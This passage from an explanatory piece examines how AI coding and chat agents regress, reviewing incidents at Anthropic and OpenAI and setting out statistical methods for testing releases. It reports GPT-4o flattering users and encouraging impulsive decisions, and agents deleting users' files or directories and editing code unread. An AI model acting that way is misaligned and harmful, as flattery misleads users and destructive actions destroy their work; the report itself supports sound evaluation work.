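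This fault was very hard to reproduce because it appeared only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations, and it could come or go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Batch size usually affects output only by swapping two nearly tied tokens, which is harmless, but here it could remove the best token altogether. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

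Three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because it was routine. Privacy rules also prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong unless a user had submitted them as feedback. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page on its status site, records the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

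### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model, and says the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the regression and judged it small enough to accept, but many users disagreed. In the terms used earlier, the company and its users had different values of δ. Anthropic announced the change in the product and made the setting easier to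 find, but most users kept the default. It restored high effort on April 7, after 34 days.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity the cached copy is gone, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. To save money at that point, engineers meant Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. The conversation still contained the agent's edits and tool calls, but only the latest block of the reasoning behind them. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions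 also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

This change got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an automated test that runs from start to finish never pauses that long. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix 15 days after the change, on April 10.

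Some customers often used idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open Claude Code sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such "stale" sessions than in new ones.

The third change was to the system prompt. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, so it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. The instruction showed no regression in several weeks of internal testing and shipped with the new model on April 16. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

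Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points. If it does, weeks of testing could have missed the drop, because by the earlier calculations, detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes nearly two thousand runs per version. Testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models, and deleting one sentence had little downside even if the drop wasn't real.

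The three changes were active at different times:

| 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning lost after an idle hour | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26–April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7–9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10–15 | No | No | No |
| April 16–19 | No | No | Yes |

Users who kept the default effort and left sessions open overnight could have seen quality decline on March 4 and again on March 26, recover partly on April 7 and fully on April 10, then decline again on April 16. Those who hadn't installed the April 10 update still had the bug. Users who had chosen high effort and never took a long break would have noticed nothing until April 16, when many people were also switching to a new model. Because all of these users were posting on a public forum at once, their reports looked like one long, vague decline that some users couldn't confirm.

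Anthropic's first public explanation was again incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had responded to the complaints by citing the lower effort setting. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported the same explanation, along with Anthropic's denial that a shortage of computing power had caused the changes. The account naming all three causes appeared on April 23. By then, according to Fortune, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and users complained that the company's replies had made them feel "gaslit".

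### An analysis of 6,852 sessions

The best-known complaint from that spring was filed on GitHub by Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The data came from the logs of Laurenzo's colleague Ben Vanik, and Claude wrote the analysis, which benvanik (2026) published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

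| | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agent had started to edit code without reading it first, and Vanik was stopping it much more often. The analysis attributes this to shorter reasoning. Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning in early March, but each hidden block still came with a signature, a string of characters whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning (the correlation was 0.97 in 7,146 blocks where both were visible). Signature lengths suggest that the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 later that month and 600 in mid-March.

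These figures leave little doubt that the agent behaved differently in March, but they don't measure how often it succeeded. An agent can read fewer files and still do the job. Interruptions come closer to measuring failure, although they also depend on how carefully the user is watching.

The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation either. Files read per edit fell week by week from 21.8 at the end of January to 6.3, 5.2 and then 2.8 in the week of February 16. That was more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort setting, so most of the decline came before any of the three changes that Anthropic later confirmed. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, wrote that from February 9 this model used adaptive thinking, a feature in which the model itself determines how long it reasons. The "good" period in the analysis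 may therefore partly reflect the previous model.

Vanik's work had changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and by early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. The analysis reports 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of the increase to wasted effort by a worse agent. The February figure can't be complete, because Vanik typed 5,608 prompts that month and each one needs at least one request. The baseline for edits is also small. The 72 edits to unread files in the good period were 6.2% of all edits, so the total was about 1,160, compared with nearly 15,000 in the March period. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, which might have supplied a better baseline.

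Vanik wrote a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced the agent to continue. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before, but that contrast is probably an artefact. He built the script because the agent had begun to stop early, and added each phrase after a particular incident, so it may not have fired earlier only because it didn't yet exist.

According to the analysis, quality fell on the day the share of blocks with hidden reasoning passed half. Cherny answered that hiding the reasoning affects only the display. The lower effort setting had arrived four days before the drop, so the timing alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

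A few hours later Cherny gave a different explanation for some of the failures. He had read five transcripts from another user who had high effort switched on throughout. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. One user found that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts kept getting failures. Adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's account, published later that month. Five transcripts that a user picked because they went wrong can't establish a cause, but they suggest that Anthropic's list may be incomplete.

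### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

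The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests failed for a different reason from Anthropic's. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everybody else's. Those users seemed to like the update. But people tend to like flattery, so sycophancy improved the test's results instead of showing up as a fault, and a test with more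 users would have had the same bias.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on its measurements and released the April update. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements are good. The case is a warning about what graders measure more than about sample sizes. The update may have been an improvement if success means user approval, but it was a regression if success means honest advice, which OpenAI did not measure.

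### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew after the GPT-5-Codex model launched on September 15, 2025. OpenAI saw no decline in its own use of the product or in its main metrics, but it took some of its best engineers off other work for a week to look for one. They removed more than 60 optional settings that could make one user's Codex differ from another's, switched all employees to the version that customers used, and improved the feedback command so they could trace a bad session to the machine it ran on. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the Codex team's results.

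They found no single large fault. They did find several small ones:

- Some older machines did slightly worse in evaluations. A statistical model of which users kept coming back gave some support to this, and OpenAI retired the machines.
- When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Performance fell with each such "compaction" in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it.
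- A bug in the code that restricts which tokens may come next sometimes made the model change language in the middle of an answer, in one example from English to Korean. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- If an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could lose work if something interrupted it in between.

The compaction result illustrates how average quality can fall without any new fault, because more people use a feature that reduces quality. Customers were also connecting more tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple set-ups. The team ruled out several other possible causes, including two months of prompt edits, the web search option and two extra line breaks around the list of tools.

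The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the programmer johnzfitch, describes a security feature that OpenAI shipped on October 1, 2025. The feature deleted certain settings before Codex started, including those that tell programs where to find shared libraries for fast arithmetic or for GPUs. Many of those programs then used slow substitutes without giving an error message. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. An agent that tests its work with such programs can run out of time even though its model and instructions haven't changed.

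OpenAI had compared successive versions of Codex from before and after October 1 and seen no decline, probably because its test machines kept their libraries in standard places, where programs could find them without the deleted settings. The fault lasted 100 days. On January 8, 2026, johnzfitch reported it with a short program that reproduced the fault, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

### Faults that never reach the record

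With that one exception, these accounts come from the companies that caused the faults, so the record contains only faults that a company found, explained and chose to publish. Readers can't use it to estimate how often agents get worse or to rank the companies, because a provider with many published incidents may look harder for faults or disclose more of them. The repair times also understate how long faults last in general, because they leave out faults that nobody has found. Faults with a dated cause, such as a configuration change, are more likely to appear in the record than a gradual decline that no single edit explains.

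Providers sometimes admit a problem without saying what caused it. In May 2026 users complained about GPT-5.5 in Codex, and within a day Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, announced that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of degradation. OpenAI never published what the issues were, according to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026). The endpoint trackers suggest that many other changes go unannounced, although most of those may be harmless.

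Outsiders also have to take the companies' denials on trust. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. No published evidence contradicts either statement, but Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort to save time and usage, which made answers worse, and a user could reasonably call that degradation.

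### How much complaints prove

Users complained before the company had found the cause in both Anthropic incidents, in the Codex investigation and in the GPT-5.5 case. These cases do not show that a wave of complaints usually means a fault. They are on record because somebody found a fault, and nobody keeps a similar list of complaints that had no fault behind them. If a product has a fault in one month out of ten, and a wave of complaints follows 90% of faults but also occurs in 30% of months without one, a wave raises the probability of a fault from 10% to only 25%.

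A report of a specific and unusual symptom is much stronger evidence. If such reports appear in half of the months with a fault and in 2% of the months without one, a single report raises the probability of a fault to about 74%. Thai words in English answers and sudden switches to Korean both came from real bugs. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI found that in most cases the user had turned off the safeguards that confine the agent, and the model had tried to redirect the setting that holds the home directory's location, then deleted the directory by mistake. An evaluation suite of a few hundred tasks would probably miss a failure this rare, but a few detailed reports were enough to find it.

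Complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 remain unexplained. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported on September 15 that praise for the model had turned to complaints within days of its release. Users writing in Chinese seemed to be affected most, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Users elsewhere complained more about failed connections. The headline says OpenAI is fixing the problem, but the only evidence is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software released that day, which some users said had helped a little. The article quotes no statement from OpenAI, and its suggestion that OpenAI was short of computing power is a guess.

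The suspicion isn't absurd, because Anthropic openly does something similar. When safety filters flag a prompt meant for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code records the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a user may not notice. Users of GPT-6 Astra could try a web page meant to identify the model from the "random" numbers it chooses, a method much like the reseller audits described earlier. 快科技 recommends the page but gives no error rate, and a product's own system prompt can make even the right model fail such a test.

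Users' measurements have often been too small to be conclusive. After the GPT-5.5 complaints in May, Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) compared a run of 21 coding tasks from May 5 with a new run from May 18. The number solved fell from 19 to 18, which Stet calls "a real directional regression". On a stricter measure, whether the solution matched the intent of the human programmer's, four tasks got worse and two got better. Chance alone would produce a split at least that bad 34% of the time. The second run was also two days after OpenAI announced its fix, so even a much larger test then couldn't have shown whether the complaints were justified.

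A viral post in April 2026 made a cruder error by comparing scores from different sets of tasks. It claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", citing a fall in its accuracy on the BridgeBench benchmark from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. According to BeInCrypto, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%. Claude Code did have faults that spring, but this comparison was not evidence of them.

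When a product has many users, complaints can increase even if nothing has changed. If a million people each give an agent five tasks a day and it succeeds 80% of the time, about 320 will see all five fail on any given day. Some will post about it, while people who had an ordinary day won't. Once a complaint has spread, others start to look for failures they would previously have ignored, so the number of posts also depends on how closely people are watching for failures.

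Users' expectations also rise. With the same agent, which succeeds at 80% of tasks, about a third of users will see their first five tasks succeed. They may well conclude that it hardly ever fails, but on average one of their next five tasks will fail. 快科技 remarks that complaints of lost intelligence follow a few days after almost every major release. Rising expectations are one reason to expect that pattern even if the models stay the same.

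Successful users also tend to move on to harder work, as Vanik did when he went from three sessions to ten. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one user suggested that growing projects were the cause. The agent had written so much documentation that reading it filled the context window, but it still worked perfectly in newer, lighter projects. The user would then be getting worse results, but going back to last month's model wouldn't fix them.

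An unexplained complaint may still be right. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems* (2026), a paying customer describes problems that began around September 1. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage at that time and reported it resolved, but the customer says the problems continued. The outage could have been the first of two faults, or the customer could have begun to notice ordinary failures after a bad week. Rerunning a saved set of earlier tasks several times would help to distinguish these explanations.

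Polls put numbers on complaints but don't remove these weaknesses. In November 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported the results of a poll on the website Android Authority. Of more than 1,200 voters, over 60% felt that Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% weren't sure and 5.6% didn't use it. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but readers chose whether to vote. If 30% of readers thought Gemini had got worse, and they were four times as likely to vote as the rest, the poll would still show 63% saying so.

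Before the poll, the site had published an article about users who found Gemini "dumber", which would have drawn people who agreed. The poll question covered every Gemini model, subscription and app at once, so nobody could tell from even an accurate answer what had changed. One commenter had last thought Gemini competitive in December 2025 and now judged it against Claude Code, so their opinion of Gemini could have fallen without Gemini getting worse. The poll also had no separate answer for people who thought Gemini had improved.

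## How a team can build these checks into its releases

Many teams that run agents have no benchmark set, a fixed set of tasks for comparing two versions. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the 31 survey respondents with deployed agents who reported their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used a model to grade them and 42% used rules.

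LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is based on 1,340 survey responses from late 2025. About 89% of organisations recorded what their agents did in some form, but only 52.4% ran them on prepared tests. Among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells software for recording and testing agents, and its customers were probably more likely than others to respond, so the true shares may be lower.

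*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications. Tools and workflows took up over 70% of the testing effort, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found conventional software tests in 87.3% of 157 agent projects, but evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in only 49.7%. Both studies looked at public code, and companies may keep their evaluation suites private, so commercial teams may test prompts more than these figures suggest.

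Even the ordinary code around the model often goes untested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) looked at the code that handles the model's output in ten large agents. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of its lines and detected 34% of the small faults the researchers inserted. The share of lines run ranged from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code.

Nobody seems to have compared teams that have a strict release process with teams that don't. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that comparative evidence on upgrades to agent components is still limited. The case for such a process therefore rests on statistics and past incidents.

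### Recording the versions

Suppose a company's support agent handles order questions (70% of tickets), billing questions (20%) and refunds (10%). Its replies are too long, so the team rewrites the prompt to shorten them.

Before testing the edit, the team saves the exact text the model receives, including anything the software inserts, such as the date. It also saves the tool definitions, the model name, the version field in the model's responses, the sampling and reasoning settings, the version of the orchestration code and a copy of any memory the agent keeps. For third-party tools, it needs a copy of the definition, not a link. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends keeping versions of the test tasks and scoring rubrics too. This record lets the team check every part it controls, but it can't reveal a hidden change by the provider.

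### Choosing the tasks

The ticket log is the best source of test tasks. Running the agent on a random sample of tickets shows how well it does ordinary work, and rerunning past failures shows whether old faults have come back. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, which is enough early on because a single edit often has a large effect at that stage.

The team should report the two sets separately, because some past failures happened by chance. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every ticket, the unchanged agent will pass about 40 of 50 tickets it previously failed. A team that ran only the new version would wrongly conclude that its edit had fixed about 40 tickets.

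A random sample of 400 tickets contains only about 40 refunds, so the overall average can hide a large drop in refund success. If the new prompt lowers success on refunds from 90% to 60% but raises it on order questions by four points, the average falls by 0.2 points. The team can add 60 more refund tickets that count only towards a separate refund result, not the overall average. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

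The suite also needs tickets on which the agent should not act, such as a greeting that calls for no tool or a request for a refund that company policy forbids. If every refund request in the suite should be granted, the team will tend to tune the agent towards granting them all.

Anthropic suggests that two experts working independently should be able to reach the same verdict on each task, and that the team should write a passing reference solution for each one. If a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the problem is usually in the task or its grader.

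Simulated customers can make a test suite unrealistic. According to 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype*, a set of conference notes, Lyft's agent did poorly in production because the simulated riders in its tests were too polite, patient and detailed. Real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. Lyft trained a model on real riders' messages and used it to simulate riders, which made the tests harder and their results closer to those in production.

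### Choosing graders and noticing when they change

Anthropic gives an example of grading an agent's handling of a refund ticket. Rules check that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. They also check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A model then judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

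Rules cost little to run and give the same result each time, but they can reject good solutions that nobody expected. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy to book a flight in a way that served the customer better, but the test marked this as a failure. Rules should therefore mostly check the final result, and require a particular step only when the step itself matters, such as verifying the customer's identity.

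A grader model can change just as the agent's model can. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, an upgrade within one model family changed scores by up to 13% of the scale. One grader version became unavailable during the study because its provider restricted access to older models. Averaging repeated grades made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

To detect such changes, a team can keep a fixed set of answers that people have graded and have the grading model regrade them at intervals. The agent can't affect these answers, so if their grades shift by more than the usual noise, the grader has changed. In the essay study, regrading the same 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts. Twenty may be too few for pass/fail grades, though. If a new grader fails 5% of the correct answers that the old one passed, there is a 36% chance that it will pass all 20 correct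 answers in a set and the team will miss the change. With 100 correct answers, the chance is below 1%.

Li runs one alarm on the product's scores and another on the human-graded examples. When the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method identified a grader change in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to diagnose because it also lowered the product's scores, but the method still attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. If both alarms go off within a set period, Li's rule always attributes the change to the grader, so the team could miss a real regression that happens at the same time. The team can check for one by using the same version of the grader to score stored traces from both versions of the agent, which requires only grading.

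Fixed examples come from older versions of the agent, so a grader that scores them accurately may still misjudge a new version that writes in a different style. People should therefore also grade a sample of the new version's answers.

### Running both versions and deciding

The team runs the old and new prompts on the same 400 tickets, on the same day and in random order. Last month's result for the old prompt isn't a reliable baseline, because the provider may have changed the model since then. Suppose the old prompt scored 92% in March, a model update in April lowered its success rate to 86%, and the new prompt would raise it to 88%. The new prompt would look four points worse than the March result, even though it is two points better than the old prompt on the current model. An update that improves the model can also hide a harmful edit.

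The team applies the confidence-interval rule described earlier, with δ at five points. It releases the new prompt if the whole interval lies below five, and otherwise blocks it if the whole interval lies above zero. Three possible results are:

| Passed only with old prompt | Passed only with new prompt | Drop | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tickets | 16 tickets | 1.0 point | −1.9 to 3.9 | Release |
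| 24 tickets | 14 tickets | 2.5 points | −0.5 to 5.5 | Inconclusive |
| 30 tickets | 14 tickets | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.2 | Block |

The team should decide in advance what it will do if the result is inconclusive, or it will tend to release the change when a deadline arrives. It can set aside more tickets for a second round, with a threshold that accounts for checking the results twice. If the result is still inconclusive, keeping the old prompt is a sensible default for an optional edit. The team can't keep an old model, though, when the provider is about to retire it. AWS suggests an automatic gate for low-risk changes and review by experts and business owners for riskier ones, such as giving an agent more autonomy.

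Red Hat describes a simpler gate that runs each query eight times and, in its example, requires the right choice of tool in 85% of runs, or at least seven of the eight. An agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time passes on a single query 94% of the time, but passes on all of 20 queries only 31% of the time. Red Hat advises starting with thresholds five to ten points below the target. If the gate requires only six correct runs, the same agent passes on all 20 queries 89% of the time, but an agent whose accuracy has dropped to 70% on one query still passes on that query 55% of the time. This kind of gate can catch severe failures but often misses losses that are small or limited to a few queries.

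### Releasing to a few customers first

AWS also recommends shadow runs, in which the new version works on copies of live requests but users see only the old version's replies. This tests the agent on users' real wording but can't show how they would respond to the new replies.

The team then gives the new version to a random 5% of customers. It assigns versions by customer rather than by ticket so that no one switches versions in the middle of a problem. Both versions run at the same time, so outside changes affect both and the comparison stays fair.

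Out of 1,000 tickets a day, the new version handles about 50. A fall from 93% to 71% shows up in one day's tickets once they are graded. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with 90% power takes about 450 tickets, or nine days.

A small release is especially useful when grades arrive late. If the team must wait seven days to see whether customers reopen their tickets, a new version released to everyone will handle 7,000 tickets before the first grade comes in. A five-point drop would cause about 350 extra failures in that time, compared with about 18 if only 5% of customers had the new version.

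A production alarm is useful only if the team can go back to the old version. AWS warns that teams that never rehearse a rollback may discover missing permissions, broken storage or mismatched versions of prompts and tools during an incident. The team should store each version's prompt, tools and orchestration together and practise restoring them. A rollback won't remove misleading notes from the agent's memory, so the team also needs a copy of the memory from before the release. It also won't recover money that the agent refunded by mistake. Huo and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which of the agent's actions need a person's approval.

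### Finding the cause

Suppose the new prompt passes every check. A month later the team moves the agent to a newer model, having tested that model only with the old prompt, and success falls to 74%. To find the cause, the team runs both prompts with both models:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 92% | 93% |
| New prompt | 92% | 74% |

In these invented figures, neither change does harm alone. Perhaps the new prompt tells the agent to ask for details "only when necessary", and the old model still asks for an order number while the new one guesses it. Testing each change separately against the original agent would miss this, because only the combination fails.

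The size of the combined effect is the prompt's effect with the new model minus its effect with the old one:

(74 − 93) − (92 − 92) = −19 points

With 100 independent runs in each cell, the standard error of this figure is about 6.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Smaller combined effects take many runs to detect. Detecting a combined effect takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple drop of the same size, because the calculation uses four noisy rates instead of two.

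If the new prompt did badly with both models, the prompt would be at fault. If both prompts did badly with the new model, the model would be at fault. If all four combinations of prompt and model did worse than last month, the team should suspect the tools, the data, the grader or the provider's servers.

When the prompt, tools, model and orchestration have all changed, there are 16 combinations of old and new parts. The team can start with the failing version and restore one old part at a time, which takes only four more versions. In the example above, restoring either the old prompt or the old model would bring success back above 90%, which suggests that the failures occur only when the new prompt and new model are used together. If two new parts each cause the same failures on their own, restoring only one old part won't help. The team should then start from the old version and add the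 new parts one at a time.

### When the provider no longer serves the old model

Pan and colleagues report that some teams keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrades break their agents' workflows. A team can do this only while the provider still offers the old model. When the provider announces a retirement date, the team should run its full suite on the old model several times before that date and keep the traces and grades.

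After that date, the team can no longer run the tests for half of the two-by-two table. It can still compare its prompts on the new model and choose the better one, and it can check whether the agent meets a minimum standard. But it can't measure the old agent's success under today's conditions.

A team can roughly estimate how much of a score change comes from the tools or the grader by also testing an unchanged agent built on an open-weight model that it runs on its own servers. Suppose the team's old agent scored 92% in March and its new one scores 85% in June, while the unchanged agent fell from 80% to 75%. Changes in the tools or the grader may then account for much of the seven-point fall. This correction is rough because such changes can affect two models differently and each score is noisy.

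### What testing costs and how to spend less

Bhardwaj's estimate of $25,000 to $75,000 for checking 50 scenarios covers only the new version. Running the old one as well doubles it.

Many agents cost much less to run than the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj assumes. In *SpecOps* (2026), 99 automated tests of agents cost about $72, or 73 cents each, and each took less than eight minutes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports spending about $1,600 on 2,000 runs of coding tasks, or 80 cents a run. Bhardwaj's own experiments, on much smaller tasks, cost about three cents a run. At 80 cents a run, Bhardwaj's 5,000 runs would cost $4,000.

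The number of runs also depends on how many separate verdicts the team wants. The support team runs 460 tickets on each of two versions, for a total of 920 runs. That is enough for a precise verdict on the whole agent and a rougher one on refunds, but not for a reliable verdict on each of 50 scenarios. The runs cost about $740 at 80 cents each, and would cost $4,600 to $13,800 at $5 to $15 each.

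A team can save more by running cheap checks often and expensive ones rarely. Red Hat runs tests with canned model replies on every proposed code change and live tests at night. A possible schedule for the support agent is:

| Check | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code tests with canned model replies | Every edit | Changes in the model's choices |
| Both versions on 20 live tickets | Every prompt or tool edit | All but the most severe drops |
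| Both versions on the full suite | Before each release | Problems that the suite doesn't cover |
| The unchanged agent on part of the suite | Every week | Small changes by the provider |

Tests with canned replies are worth having because they find ordinary bugs at almost no cost. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to build them from traces, but evaluates the method only through case studies. Xiong and colleagues wrote a program that generates tests for the code around the model. It found 122 bugs in current agents, 69 of which developers had confirmed by publication. However, its tests detected only 43 of 250 earlier bugs in the agents.

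A smaller suite costs proportionally less to run. The team can drop near-copies of the same ticket with little risk. Dropping rare kinds of ticket is riskier because nobody will notice if the agent stops handling them.

Recorded traces can be reused without running the agent again, which makes them good for testing a new grader. They can't replace running a changed agent, because it may soon leave the recorded path. Suppose the agent looked up the returns policy at its third step in a recorded run, but with the new prompt it would issue a refund there instead. The recording contains the policy page but no response to a refund request, so it can't show what would happen next. Bhardwaj lists the evaluation of deliberately altered agents among the checks that need no new runs, but those agents also have to be run unless traces from them already exist.

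A team can test a planned change to a tool before building it. Microsoft (2026) describes intercepting the agent's requests and returning the responses that the changed tool would give, and says this shortens a test from days to minutes. The model still makes its own choices, so the test can reveal a real change in behaviour, provided the finished tool responds in the same way as the simulated one.

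### Objections to fixed suites

Red Hat advises teams that add tools every week and often rewrite their prompts to wait until the agent is more stable before writing test queries, because the queries would become outdated faster than they add value. That is reasonable for tests that list the expected tools, but a test that checks whether the right customer received the right refund will stay valid through most rewrites. To keep the tests current, the team can also replace part of its random sample with recent tickets each month. Scores don't need to be comparable from month to month, because the team runs both versions of the agent afresh each time.

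Keeping a large suite current still takes work. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how the video-editing company Descript built a suite from real users' projects. The suite gives results on quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change, and the company uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide further improvements.

As an agent improves, it may pass nearly every task in the suite that measures progress. Anthropic moves such tasks to a suite that checks for regressions, where the aim is a pass rate near 100%. A drop of a given size takes fewer runs to detect on these easy tasks. Detecting a fall from 99% to 96% takes about 460 runs per version, roughly a quarter as many as detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. But easy tickets won't reveal a change that makes the agent worse only on difficult ones, so the team needs to keep adding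 harder tickets.

Developers can also tune an agent to its suite, even without meaning to. If ten prompts each have a true success rate of 90% and a team tries them all on 200 tickets, the best will score about 93% by luck. The team should keep some tickets hidden from developers and use them only for the release decision. If developers need to read one of those tickets to fix a fault, the team can move it to the visible suite and replace it with a new one.
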